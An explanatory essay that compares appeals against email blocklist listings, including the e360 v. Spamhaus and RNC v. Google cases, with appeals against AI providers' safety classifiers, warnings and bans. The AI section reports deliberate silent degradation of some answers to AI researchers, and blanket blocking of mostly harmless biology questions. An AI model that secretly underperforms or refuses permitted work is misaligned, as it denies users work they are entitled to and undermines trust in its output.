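# Appeals for Users Wrongly Flagged by AI Safety Classifiers, and What Email Blocklists Teach

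## How automated abuse flags work and what an appeal is

Operators of large online services cannot read everything that passes through them, so they rely on automated systems to detect abuse. Mail servers reject messages from senders on a blocklist, a published list of internet addresses or domains linked to spam and other abuse. AI companies run safety classifiers, models that score requests, answers and accounts for signs of prohibited use. Either system can flag someone as abusive, which may lead to a penalty ranging from one rejected message to a closed account. Some of the people penalized have done nothing wrong. An appeal is a request to review and reverse the flag or the penalty.

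Suppose an architects' office rents a new server and begins sending mail from 192.0.2.99. A blocklist still includes that address because its previous user sent spam. The office's first invoice bounces within seconds, with an error message that names the list. The office manager looks up the address on the list operator's website, reports that it has changed hands and asks for its removal. The operator deletes the entry. Mail servers that use the list store the old result for minutes or hours, then check again and accept the invoices. Clients whose servers do not use that list receive the office's mail throughout.

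The second invented case is a freelance programmer whom software companies pay to attack their products and report security flaws. The programmer uses an AI model to write the test attacks. Some replies stop halfway. Then the programmer gets a notice that a weaker model has answered instead, and a week later a warning by email. Later, the AI company closes the account. The programmer fills in an appeal form, describes the contract behind the work, and waits. An employee of the AI company rereads the flagged conversations and reopens the account, which nobody outside the company could have done.

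### How a mail server checks a blocklist

When one mail server connects to another, the receiving server sees the numerical internet (IP) address of the connecting machine. It can check that address against a blocklist through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which ordinarily turns names such as example.com into addresses. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the procedure. The receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers in the address, adds the blocklist's domain name, and sends an ordinary DNS query for the resulting name. For a list at bad.example.com, the office's address, 192.0.2.99, becomes 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.

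If the address is not on the list, the reply is NXDOMAIN, the standard code for a name that does not exist. If it is on the list, the reply is an A record, which normally holds an address but here holds a code, by convention 127.0.0.2. Addresses that begin with 127 always refer to a computer's own internal connection, so software that mistakes the code for a real address sends no traffic to someone else's machine. A TXT record can also give the reason for the listing, and receiving servers often copy it into the error message returned to the sender. The architects learned which list to approach from such a message.

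The last digits of the code can give more detail. Spamhaus, which publishes several blocklists, uses 127.0.0.2 for addresses it links to spam operations and 127.0.0.4 for machines infected with malware, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The codes 127.0.0.10 and 127.0.0.11 mark address ranges, often home broadband lines, that should not send mail directly to the internet. These range listings do not imply wrongdoing, and Spamhaus warns website owners that using them to block visitors will shut out large numbers of legitimate users. Codes that begin 127.255.255 report a fault in the query, such as a misspelt list name or too many lookups. Under Levine's memo, however, mail servers should treat any A record as a listing. A server that follows this rule exactly can reject mail from everyone because its administrator exceeded the query limit, and the blocked senders would have no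 listing to remove.

The receiver decides what to do after a positive answer. Many servers check several lists in turn and reject the connection at the first match. Others combine the answer with other signs of spam into a score. *DNS Blocklist Basics* (Stith, 2020) describes a third option, which is to accept the message and tag it for closer filtering. Outright rejection has one advantage for an innocent sender, who receives a notice of the failure and its cause. When a filter scores a message into a spam folder instead, the sender may get no sign that it happened.

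### Who does the blocking

Lewis and Sergeant (2012) write in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* that blocklist operators "are expressing an opinion" and that a list without users blocks nothing. The postmaster who chose to consult the list, not its operator, is responsible for the filtering decision. On this view, the architects' office can appeal to the list operator, who can withdraw the opinion, or to each receiving administrator, who can disregard it.

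The second route works less well in practice than in principle. Lewis and Sergeant report that tens of thousands of sites use the popular lists and that many of them monitor the results poorly. One entry can therefore cause many identical rejections that no administrator has thought about. A few operators who wanted to close down a list have even added the whole internet to it to make the remaining users notice. M3AAWG's *Help* (2014), a guide for blocked senders from an industry working group on messaging abuse, accordingly directs them to the organisation that compiles an external list, not to the mailbox provider that uses it. Spamhaus' *Contact Center* sends anyone who wants an entry removed to an online checker, which it calls "the only path to resolution".

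Many mailbox providers also keep internal blocklists, so the same company can both list a sender and refuse its mail. A sender on an internal list has to appeal to that company, and M3AAWG's guide states that nobody can force a receiving domain to accept mail it does not want. M3AAWG also warns that most lists give no notice before a listing, that error messages sometimes name the wrong list, and that senders should not count on an operator to tell them exactly why they are listed. A blocked sender may therefore have to work out which list it is on, and why, before it can appeal.

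The arrangement goes back to 1997, when the internet engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began to keep a list of addresses that had sent them spam or behaved in other ways they objected to. The list became known as the Real-time Blackhole List. They first distributed it as a feed for routers, so that networks could block all traffic from a listed address, including web pages. Many network managers wanted to block only the mail, so Rand and Vixie also published the list through the DNS, and that version soon became more popular than the router feed.

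The list affected spammers who worked from fixed addresses, so, according to Lewis and Sergeant, they began to relay messages through other people's unsecured mail servers and badly written web forms. New lists covered those machines too, which meant that owners who had been careless but had never sent spam could now be listed. By January 2012 more than 700 public blocklists were in operation, with very different purposes and standards. The larger ones now handle too many cases for people to review each one. In 2020, by Stith's figures, Spamhaus analysed 7.5 billion mail connections and assessed 3 million domains a day, using machine learning and spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses.

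### How an AI company flags and penalises

An AI provider sees far more of its users than a blocklist operator sees of a sender, and it can act at many more points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, the company's AI model, each prompted or trained to detect one kind of violation during the conversation. They check requests, answers and whatever the model reads along the way, including files, web search results and stored memory, so Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that text they never typed can trigger a block. Another system summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for conduct that looks abusive only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda campaign.

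The mildest response to a flag affects a single reply. The company can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer away from harm, or stop the answer altogether. The next most severe response is to switch to a weaker model. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system usually passes it to a model from the less capable Opus line, with a notice of the switch and a label on the answer.

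Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately weakened some answers to AI researchers and developers without telling them, and expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Users who did not know about the restriction could not appeal it. Anthropic's help page now lists this kind of work, a narrow set of tasks in developing large language models, among the cases where users see the switch.

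Mid-level measures affect the account temporarily. OpenAI may delay a reply while a second automated check runs, and a user with many recent requests about hacking or biology may face that check on every request, whatever its subject. The company says a notice of this check does not by itself mean it has found a violation, but the user still has to wait. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters" for people who repeatedly break the rules, which the company removes after a period with few or no violations. Because these filters make detection more sensitive, someone whom the classifiers have wrongly counted as a repeat offender is likely to be wrongly flagged more often.

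The next steps are formal warnings, temporary suspensions and bans. OpenAI uses all three, and its bans may extend to the same person's other accounts. Google first emails developers who use its Gemini models about their use case, then limits their usage, suspends their access temporarily and finally closes it permanently. Permanent closure can also cover other Google services, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

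Human reviewers enter the process at different points. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, states that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. Google's employees may confirm or correct a classifier's finding. If an employee reviewed the case before the ban, an appeal is a second review by the same company.

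Only the more severe measures come with a full appeal. Users who have a reply blocked or are switched to a weaker model mostly have just a feedback button. OpenAI says this feedback helps improve its systems but does not immediately lift the extra checks on an account. Users whose legitimate requests it repeatedly blocks can write to support. OpenAI includes an appeal link in notices of warnings, suspensions and closures. A user banned by Anthropic must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the company's Safeguards team handles the appeal.

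The team that hears appeals also writes Anthropic's usage policy, builds the detection systems, enforces the policy and sets the penalties. In email, only internal blocklists come close to this. Concentrating these roles has two advantages for a wrongly banned user. The provider already holds the disputed conversations, while a blocklist operator knows only what reached its own traps and its partners' networks. The provider can also reverse a mistake everywhere at once, without waiting for thousands of other servers to update. But the programmer in the second case has no equivalent of the client whose mail server ignores the blocklist, and there is no outside party whose judgment the company could decide to stop trusting.

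Google sells access to Anthropic's models on its cloud, monitors their use to enforce Anthropic's terms, and can suspend customers from its cloud services. For Claude Fable 5, it also requires customers to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Having two companies monitor the same user adds a second source of flags, but it doesn't add a reviewer independent of both.

### What counts as a mistake

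A false positive is a flag on someone who did not do what the rule forbids. A false negative is abuse that the system misses. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends on how much harm each does.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because it judged that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. It openly accepted that many harmless users would be switched to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the almost certainly benign requests that the classifier still catches a "safety margin". In August 2026, a retrained classifier narrowed this margin and cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had expected flags on harmless requests and preferred them to the risk of helping someone build a weapon, so an appeal showing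 only that a request was harmless would have given it no new information.

Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the category it is meant to catch. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are inside the category because the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons, so a classifier that stops an innocent vaccine researcher has worked as designed. Email has a similar problem. Lewis and Sergeant point out that a machine infected with malware may go on sending its owner's ordinary mail, so a correct blocklist entry can stop legitimate messages. Better detection would not help the researcher or the machine's owner. They need a narrower rule or some way to show who they are.

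### What an appeal can contest

A user who appeals can dispute the facts, how the rule was interpreted, who acted, or the size of the penalty, and each kind of dispute requires different evidence.

A dispute about facts concerns whether the prohibited activity happened. Blocklist operators have published bad entries because data was corrupted, detection misfired, or they accidentally restored entries they had already removed. An AI classifier may mistake a patient's question about lab results for a harmful request. A person who reads the record can usually settle such cases.

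In other cases, everyone agrees on what the user typed but not on whether it was abuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer planning to fix a program or from someone planning to break into it. The programmer's appeal is one of these cases. An attacker would have written much the same conversations, so the reviewer has to rely on the contract with the client.

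The architects' ground for appeal was mistaken identity, since the spam was real but somebody else had sent it. The equivalent case in AI is a stolen password or a leaked API key, the credential a customer's software uses to call the model. OpenAI asks appellants for the dates of any suspected unauthorised access and what they have done to secure the account. A business that builds its own product on a provider's model faces a similar problem every day, because its thousands of users may appear to the provider as one account.

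Finally, a user may concede the breach but object that the penalty lasts too long or affects too many people. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off an entire organisation over suspicious hacking activity if the organisation does not give each end user a separate identifier. If it does, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The same objection applies to blocklists that list a whole range of addresses because of a few bad ones. OpenAI's suspension lasts seven days, so an appeal that takes eight days to decide cannot restore access any sooner.

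## Lawsuits over spam labels: e360 v. Spamhaus and the Republican Party v. Google

A sender who can't persuade a blocklist operator or mailbox provider to remove a flag can still sue. In 2006 a small email marketing company, e360 Insight, sued Spamhaus for naming it as a spammer. It won $11.7 million after Spamhaus stopped defending the case, but an appeal court cut the award to $3 five years later. In 2022 the Republican National Committee, the Republican Party's national organisation, sued Google because Gmail had sent its messages to users' spam folders, and lost. No court in either case decided whether the flag had been a mistake.

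### Liability without a trial

Kocoras (2010), the trial judge in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project*, wrote that David Linhardt's company, e360, operated from March 2003 to January 2008. It sent more than 6.6 billion messages advertising other businesses' products, mostly to addresses it rented from third parties. Spamhaus put e360 and Linhardt on its Register of Known Spam Operations, a list of people and businesses that at least three internet providers have thrown off for breaking their terms of use. The appeal judge, Ripple (2007), in *E360 Insight v. the Spamhaus Project*, dated the listing to December 2003, while Kocoras wrote that the listings began in 2006. e360 maintained that no provider had thrown it off, and that it had told Spamhaus about the mistake without result. The providers' records could probably have settled the first claim.

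Linhardt and e360 sued in an Illinois state court for defamation and for interference with their existing contracts and future business. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, moved the case to a federal court and filed an answer with fourteen defences, including that the court had no authority over it. A month later its lawyer announced that Spamhaus would take no further part in the case. The judge told the lawyer to warn Spamhaus that defeat was now "a dead-bang certainty". Spamhaus (2011) later blamed a procedural blunder by the law firm it had hired.

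When a defendant abandons a case, an American court can enter a default judgment. The court treats the facts alleged in the complaint as true, but the plaintiff still has to prove the amount of the loss. On 13 September 2006 Kocoras awarded e360 the full $11,715,000 that Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement. He also issued an injunction that barred Spamhaus from listing e360 again without "clear and convincing evidence" that e360 had broken US law, and required Spamhaus to post a notice on its website for six months stating that e360 was not a spammer. e360 soon complained that Spamhaus was disobeying the order. In October Kocoras (2006), in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*, declined to start contempt proceedings but left e360 free to ask again.

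The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Illinois, upheld liability in August 2007 because Spamhaus had knowingly dropped its defences and could not raise them again after losing. The judges vacated the rest of the judgment. Ripple wrote that Linhardt's statement listed lost contracts and a total but gave no information about dealings with those customers before the listing.

The injunction failed because it went much further than the default justified. The default established only that the label was false when Spamhaus first published it. That did not entitle e360 to "a free pass for all time", and Spamhaus could list the company again on new evidence. The injunction also replaced Spamhaus' own criterion, breaches of providers' terms, with breaches of US law. It put the burden on Spamhaus to justify future statements before anyone had shown them to be wrong, which raised free speech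 problems that the judges left undecided.

So the law treated the first listing as false without anyone having checked whether it was. Spamhaus has since accused e360 of hiding behind shell companies, promoting counterfeit goods and sending much of its mail through hijacked computers. A court could have heard evidence on these accusations if Spamhaus had stayed in the case. John Levine, whose memo on blocklists the previous section drew on, was well informed but had taken a side. In *Spamhaus Appeal* (2007), a post on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, he wrote that users of his network had received quite a lot of e360's spam since the default, so Spamhaus was free to list the company again.

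### Why $11.7 million became $3

With liability settled, e360 had only to show what the listing had cost it. The amounts moved as follows.

| Date | Amount | What it was | Why it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | $11,715,000 | Default award | The sworn statement did not prove the losses |
| September 2008 | $135,173,577 | New claim by e360 | The judge struck out everything above $11.7 million because e360 had disclosed it so late |
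| March 2010, just before trial | $122,271,346 | Revised claim | Late, over the limit and unreliable |
| March 2010, closing argument | $30,000,000 | Revised claim | No reliable method behind it |
| June 2010 | $27,002 | Award after trial | It measured revenue, not profit |
| September 2011 | $3 | Final award | |

Linhardt reached the original $11,715,000 by adding $2,465,000 for lost contracts with three customers to $9,250,000 for the lost value of the business. For the second figure, he multiplied 45 million email addresses by 25 cents each, which gave $11,250,000, and subtracted the $2 million he thought the company was then worth. Kocoras traced the 25 cents to the asking price for another company's database. No evidence showed that anyone had paid that price, and the other company owned its addresses, while e360 rented nearly all of the ones it used.

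Linhardt calculated the later, larger claims by multiplying revenue per message by the number of blocked messages, a formula he called "very simple." Both inputs were badly wrong. For 2004 he used revenue of $29.85 per thousand messages, although the accounts implied no more than $5.09. For 2007 he used $6.73, while the accounts implied $0.21. In one advertising campaign, 1.26% of the messages sent had led to a click, but his calculation used 11.25% without explanation.

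To estimate the number of blocked messages, Linhardt assumed that if a domain such as yahoo.com returned a single error mentioning Spamhaus, it had blocked all of e360's mail for the entire year. He arrived at about 3 billion. But e360's own records for 2006 showed that people at 19 of the 100 domains in question had received and clicked on its advertisements. Those 19 domains held 42 million of the 71 million addresses in e360's active records. Because receiving servers act separately, a blocked sender has no central count of lost mail to use as evidence in court.

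e360's accounts showed about $332,000 in profit over its whole five years, and its $135 million claim was more than 400 times that. Kocoras concluded that e360's own profit was even lower, because the accounts included the income of sister companies.

The remaining evidence was testimony about three customers, who had together paid e360 roughly $27,000 a month ($6,000, $15,000 and $6,000). Linhardt wanted four years of these payments, but the judge allowed one month because Linhardt had testified that long contracts were unusual in the industry. The other two dollars were nominal damages, a token sum for a wrong without proven loss. One dollar was for defamation and the other was for interference with future business.

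Spamhaus appealed again and won again. Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, explained that a business that loses a sale also saves the costs of making it, so only the lost profit counts as damage. e360 argued that the messages had already gone out, so all the revenue would have been profit. But Linhardt had admitted that e360 paid royalties whenever its messages earned money, and e360 had offered no evidence of how much of the $27,000 would have remained. The court therefore replaced the $27,000 with $1 in nominal damages, the third such award in the case.

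This is a poor test of what a careful plaintiff could recover. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning under oath, and e360 missed court deadlines and named sixteen new witnesses so late that the judge refused to hear them. Hamilton wrote that e360 managed to "snatch defeat from the jaws of certain victory". A company with cost records and letters from customers who left because of the listing would surely have done better. But it might not have done enormously better, because e360's best evidence was three lost customers whose business came to $27,000 a month before costs.

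### The Republican complaint and the campaign email study

The RNC had more money and better lawyers than e360, and Google defended itself from the start. The committee sued in California in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. Liedtke (2022) reported for the Associated Press that it accused Google of "discriminating" against it by sending its messages to spam, hurting both fundraising and voter turnout. Google denied this. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary of the complaint in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), Google diverted the messages for a short period each month from February to September 2022.

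The complaint relied on an academic study, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at North Carolina State University, set up 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed these accounts to the mailing lists of 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates in the 2020 elections, and collected 318,108 messages over five months. They did not open, move or delete any messages in 66 of the accounts, and they counted what went to spam.

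In those untouched accounts, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican messages and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook marked 75.4% of Republican messages and 95.8% of Democratic ones. Yahoo also marked more Democratic mail than Republican, by 14.2%. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* noted that the complaint cited the Gmail figures.

The Gmail gap is large, and the accounts had signed up for the mail. A real subscriber who wanted to hear from Republican candidates would have had good reason to complain if two thirds of their messages went to spam. The totals do not explain the gap, however. Campaigns differ in how often they write, whom they write to and how they word their appeals, and any of these can affect a filter. Iqbal and colleagues found that Gmail marked a larger share of each party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more of it, with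 a correlation of about 0.45 for both, which suggests that at least one factor other than party influenced the filtering.

Unlike in ordinary accounts, nobody opened messages in the untouched accounts or moved them out of the spam folder. Google defines spam as mail that the user does not want, and without those actions the filter could not learn what the user wanted. The researchers used the other 36 accounts to test what happened when someone read the messages or moved them between folders.

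The researchers saw only the filter's output, so the study could not show that anyone at Google intended the result. It also covered emails from candidates in 2020, while the lawsuit was about the RNC's own emails in 2022. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026), a law professor's account of the case, reports that the researchers themselves criticised how the RNC read their study. Goldman thinks the RNC misread it deliberately.

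### How the RNC lost

The trial judge, Daniel Calabretta, dismissed the first version of the complaint in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him calling the RNC's theory about Google's motives "pure speculation". The RNC then added new allegations. It claimed that the diversions had stopped once it sued in October 2022, even though it was sending more mail than before. It also claimed that it had targeted people who had recently engaged with its messages, and that Google's own data showed its spam rate within Google's suggested limits. These allegations are more specific and at least consistent with unfair treatment, but Calabretta dismissed the case again in 2024.

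On 16 January 2026 three appeal judges affirmed that decision. Most of the claims failed because the RNC was not Google's customer.

Under California law, a "common carrier", a business that offers to carry people, goods or messages for the public, owes special duties to the people who use it. The judges doubted that this law applied to email. Even if it did, Google provides filtering to Gmail users, and the RNC sent its mail through another service. The state's civil rights act forbids businesses to discriminate, but it protects only people who deal with a business or who try to and meet discriminatory terms, and the RNC had done neither.

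The negligence claim required a "special relationship" between the RNC and Google. The Ninth Circuit accepted that harm to the RNC was arguably foreseeable, but the RNC had shown little about the size of its loss or the link to Google's conduct. The judges also thought that a duty of care towards senders might deter useful spam filtering, and that this danger outweighed the limited harm in the case.

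The RNC had also asked for an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which required it to show a threat of further misconduct. It could not do so because its own complaint stated that the diversions had stopped, a fact it had offered as its best sign of bad faith. Its last claim, intentional interference with its business, required an independently wrongful act, and none remained once the other claims had failed.

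The judges did not need to find that Gmail's filter was accurate or neutral to reach this ruling. They designated it non-precedential, so it does not bind other courts. Its main reasoning would also apply poorly to a banned user of an AI service, who has an account with the company and has agreed to its terms. That user would face other obstacles, starting with whatever those terms allow the company to do.

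Goldman expected the RNC to petition the Supreme Court, but the suit appears to be over. The usual 90-day limit for a petition ran out in April 2026, and that August The Philadelphia Inquirer described the suit as one the courts had dismissed. A separate Republican complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had already failed. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, Republicans argued in that complaint that Google had in effect aided the Democrats by filtering out more Republican fundraising mail.

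### Immunity for blocking in good faith

US law also protects filter operators through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which came up in both cases, though neither depended on it. Section 230 is best known for shielding websites from liability for what their users post. Its paragraph (c)(2) also protects an online service from civil liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". A companion clause protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material, a description that fits blocklist operators well. The test is what the service considers objectionable, so a service can be wrong about a message and still be protected.

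Courts had applied the paragraph to mail filters well before the RNC sued. Holomaxx, a bulk email company, sued Microsoft and Yahoo in California for blocking its messages. In 2011 Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed the complaint against Microsoft. He reasoned that Microsoft could reasonably class large amounts of unwanted mail as harassing, and that Holomaxx had offered no facts suggesting bad faith. Holomaxx also objected that Microsoft would not discuss its reasons in detail. Fogel found that Microsoft had no legal duty to do so, or to provide a remedy for the blocking, because such a duty would discourage the filtering that Congress had wanted to encourage. After reviewing the Holomaxx rulings, Balasubramani concluded in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus* that bulk senders who sue over filtering face "a long and uphill road".

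e360 had gone down the same road in a separate suit against the internet provider Comcast. Judge James Zagel ruled for Comcast in 2008 under the same paragraph, reasoning that the immunity would mean very little if a provider first had to prove in court that what it had blocked was spam. Spamhaus reports that this order formally called e360 a spammer. Zagel's actual remark was milder, that some people and perhaps most would call it one. He had no need to decide the point. In one case the default kept the truth of the label out of court, and in the other the immunity did.

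Spamhaus never benefited from this law in its own case. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, describes Section 230 as a viable defence that was lost in the procedural confusion. If Spamhaus had stayed in court and relied on it, e360 might well have lost in the first year.

This leaves an honest sender in a weak position. Most wrongful flags are sincere mistakes, which the paragraph protects. The exception for bad faith is hard to use because the company that runs the filter holds the evidence of why it blocked someone. A sender generally has to allege specific facts before a court will order the company to hand over documents, but without those documents the sender may have few facts to allege. Calabretta dismissed the RNC's first complaint as speculation, though an outsider could hardly have offered much else.

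Defenders of the immunity reply that removing it would be worse for everyone who uses email. TechFreedom, a think tank that filed a brief on Google's side, warned that the RNC's argument would make every filtering decision a possible federal case, and that courts are not equipped to second-guess probabilistic filters. Spammers would have the strongest reason to sue, since they have the most blocked mail. e360, for example, kept a non-profit in litigation for five years over claims that its own accounts contradicted.

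The reply is persuasive about damages for each blocked message but weaker on explanations, since a company could be required to give a reason without being liable for getting it wrong. European law takes that approach, as a later section discusses.

Both plaintiffs would have lost even without Section 230 immunity. Calabretta rejected Google's Section 230 defence the second time, wrongly in Goldman's opinion, but the RNC still lost. The appeal judges did not discuss the immunity. e360 had no immunity to overcome, but it could not prove its loss. A blocked sender who got past Section 230 would still have to show that the filter's operator owed it a duty and prove what it lost from the breach.

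### What political pressure changed

While the RNC's appeal was pending, Republican consultants at the firm Targeted Victory complained in the summer of 2025 that Gmail was marking messages with links to WinRed, the party's main online fundraising platform, as dangerous. They claimed that messages with links to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, arrived as normal. On 28 August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) warned that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice and "could lead to an FTC investigation and potential enforcement action".

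The letter relied largely on press reports and on comments Republican committees had sent to the agency. Google replied that its filters apply equally to senders of any ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

People who run spam traps had a different explanation from Ferguson's. Atro Tossavainen, whose Estonian company Koli-Lõks monitors large numbers of traps, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that WinRed's mail hit them far more often than ActBlue's. The company's graph showed WinRed's hits rising almost fourfold in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who heads the blocklist SURBL, saw the same pattern and said political content had nothing to do with it. WinRed disagrees and asserts that the outside list services Google used had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If true, that would be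 hard to reconcile with a purely technical standard.

The trap evidence is better than anything in the FTC letter, because hits on traps suggest that a sender did not get its addresses from willing subscribers. But the number of hits rises with the amount of mail as well as with the share of bad addresses. Many of the Koli-Lõks traps are also on old domains that once belonged to real organisations, so some hits may come from stale subscriptions rather than bought lists.

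Within weeks, Gmail had stopped using the list that flagged WinRed links, Barrabi (2025) reported on 15 September in *Google scraps Gmail ‘blacklist’ that labeled GOP fundraiser emails ‘dangerous’*. WinRed says Google later wrote to Ferguson, promising to stop using third-party blocklists of this kind.

The following August, Google announced a programme for political senders in the United States, to start on 8 September 2026. According to Greenwood, a campaign or committee that is registered with an election authority and passes an identity check can become a "verified sender", whose messages go to the inbox. A sender is in breach if users mark more than 0.3% of its messages as spam over 14 days. Google had tried a similar exemption in 2022 and let it lapse early in 2023.

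The FTC has apparently brought no case over Gmail. MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) reported at the end of August that the agency was considering a suit against YouTube, another Google service, over videos it had removed. Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson’s Ridiculous Crusade* dismisses the legal basis of the Gmail letter as nonsense. No court has ruled on that question, and courts may never have to, because Google gave way.

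Republican senders therefore got through pressure what they had failed to get in court, including a published standard they can check themselves against. Nobody established that the flags had been wrong. If the trap operators are right, Google dropped a source of accurate warnings. The new route is open only to political organisations, so a business whose email is wrongly sent to spam is no better off.

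### Lawsuits as a way of correcting errors

A wrongly listed business needs its mail to arrive this week, but these lawsuits took years. e360 waited five years for a final judgment and went out of business in less than two, after which an order to delist it would have been useless. The RNC's case took three years and three months, and the diversions had ended in the month it sued. The lawsuit may have prompted Google to look at the problem, as the RNC implied. That would be a success of a kind, but only for a plaintiff whose complaint makes national news.

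Defending a blocklist in court was also expensive. Spamhaus could afford its appeals because the Chicago firm Jenner & Block worked on them for free, and the court awarded it the legal costs of the last one. A smaller blocklist might have given in to the first demand, even if its listing was correct. Few blocked senders could afford such a case either, and the architects' office with the bounced invoices would spend more on the first lawyer's letter than it had lost.

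It may be getting easier for large senders to prove their losses. In July 2026, university researchers Cameron Ellis in Iowa and Lars Powell in Alabama published an estimate of what spam filtering had cost Republican fundraising, which Barrabi (2026) summarises in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. From 30 June to 15 September 2025, first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal levels across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Earlier, from February to April, they fell 83% on Outlook alone. Over both periods, the researchers estimated that 142,126 donations were missing, worth $117 million.

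Comparing a blocked period with a normal one is a far sounder method than Linhardt's, and it addresses the gap that the appeal judges found in the RNC's case. But the total works out at about $823 for each missing first donation, which seems high for someone giving for the first time through an emailed link, so it may include gifts those donors would have made later. A loss also doesn't show that the flag was wrong, because a correct flag on a sender with bad address lists would reduce its donations too. A court would want to know whether the flag was correct.

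The lawsuits produced almost no information on that question. e360 asked the court to make Spamhaus name the people who decided on the listing. The judge refused because the deadline for such requests had passed, and Hamilton saw no harm in the refusal, since the default had already settled liability. e360 also hoped that Spamhaus' staff could tell it who used the list and how much mail they had blocked. The staff were unlikely to know, because Spamhaus gave the list away online without recording who consulted it. The RNC's case ended at the pleading stage, before a plaintiff can normally demand internal documents, and Google never had to explain in court how Gmail had scored any message.

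WinRed got closer to the evidence by asking SURBL in 2025 why it had marked some of WinRed's domains or addresses as a risk. Dijkxhoorn told KrebsOnSecurity that SURBL had replied with the likely causes. He said WinRed showed no interest in looking into them and answered only that SURBL was interfering with US elections. WinRed did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

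## The blocklist operators' code of practice and how removal works

SURBL chose to answer WinRed, though no law required it to explain the listing. Blocklist operators have had a written code of practice since January 2012, and it calls for prompt replies to such questions. Lewis and Sergeant wrote the code, which was published as RFC 6471 in the numbered series that internet engineers use to issue standards and advice. It represents the consensus of the Anti-Spam Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force.

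Nobody enforces the code. Its status is "informational", so it is not an internet standard and cannot become one. Its capitalised MUST and SHOULD only describe how a well-managed list behaves, whereas in technical standards MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks one that an operator may set aside for good reason. The only sanction is that mail administrators can stop using a list. The code covers only public lists, so it does not apply to a mailbox provider's internal blocklist.

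### What an operator should publish

An operator may choose any listing criteria it likes, but it must keep to them and should publish them clearly, because administrators who reject mail based on a listing need to know what it means. Some operators had been adding the addresses of people who had insulted them, and Lewis and Sergeant's code allows even these "spite listings" if the operator discloses the practice. But a list that claims to cover only unsecured mail relays must not contain anything else.

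Under the code, operators have to explain what they are trying to catch, but they can keep their algorithms secret. NordSpam, a small list whose staff check every entry by hand, withholds its exact criteria, as the code allows, because publishing them might show spammers how to avoid a listing.

Operators should also keep an audit trail for every listing, preferably a public one. They may leave out whatever would help spammers, especially the addresses of spam traps. A spammer who learned a trap's address could delete it from the mailing list and keep writing to everyone else. For the same reason, M3AAWG advises senders against asking for a trap's address in order to remove it. The operator will probably conclude that the sender does not want to fix its mailing list, and the listing may last longer. M3AAWG suggests that senders instead look for addresses where messages are never opened, since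 mail sent to traps goes unopened.

An honest sender may therefore have to find the fault, or dispute the listing, without seeing the messages that led to it. Spamhaus gives out no spam samples for its CSS list, an automatic list of addresses that send low-quality mail, though it may share other details if a machine has been hacked. *DNS Procedures for removals* explains that Tornevall, a smaller blocklist, no longer stores spam messages, to protect recipients' data. Administrators had used those messages to trace where spam came from.

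### Why listings should expire

Owners fix their servers and addresses change hands, but an entry stays until something removes it. The architects' office in the first section inherited its listing this way. Under the code, listings are therefore temporary unless the reason for them still exists. Lewis and Sergeant add from experience that on some automated lists, the error rate rises with the time since the last detection.

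How long an entry should last depends on how the list finds abuse. A list with fast automated detection can let entries expire very quickly, because it will soon catch a spammer who starts again. Trend Micro keeps addresses in one of its databases for between five minutes and 12 hours, depending on how often it has added them before. Lists of known bad actors may keep entries for a very long time, or delete them only after someone asks and the operator has checked. Operators should periodically review entries they made by hand.

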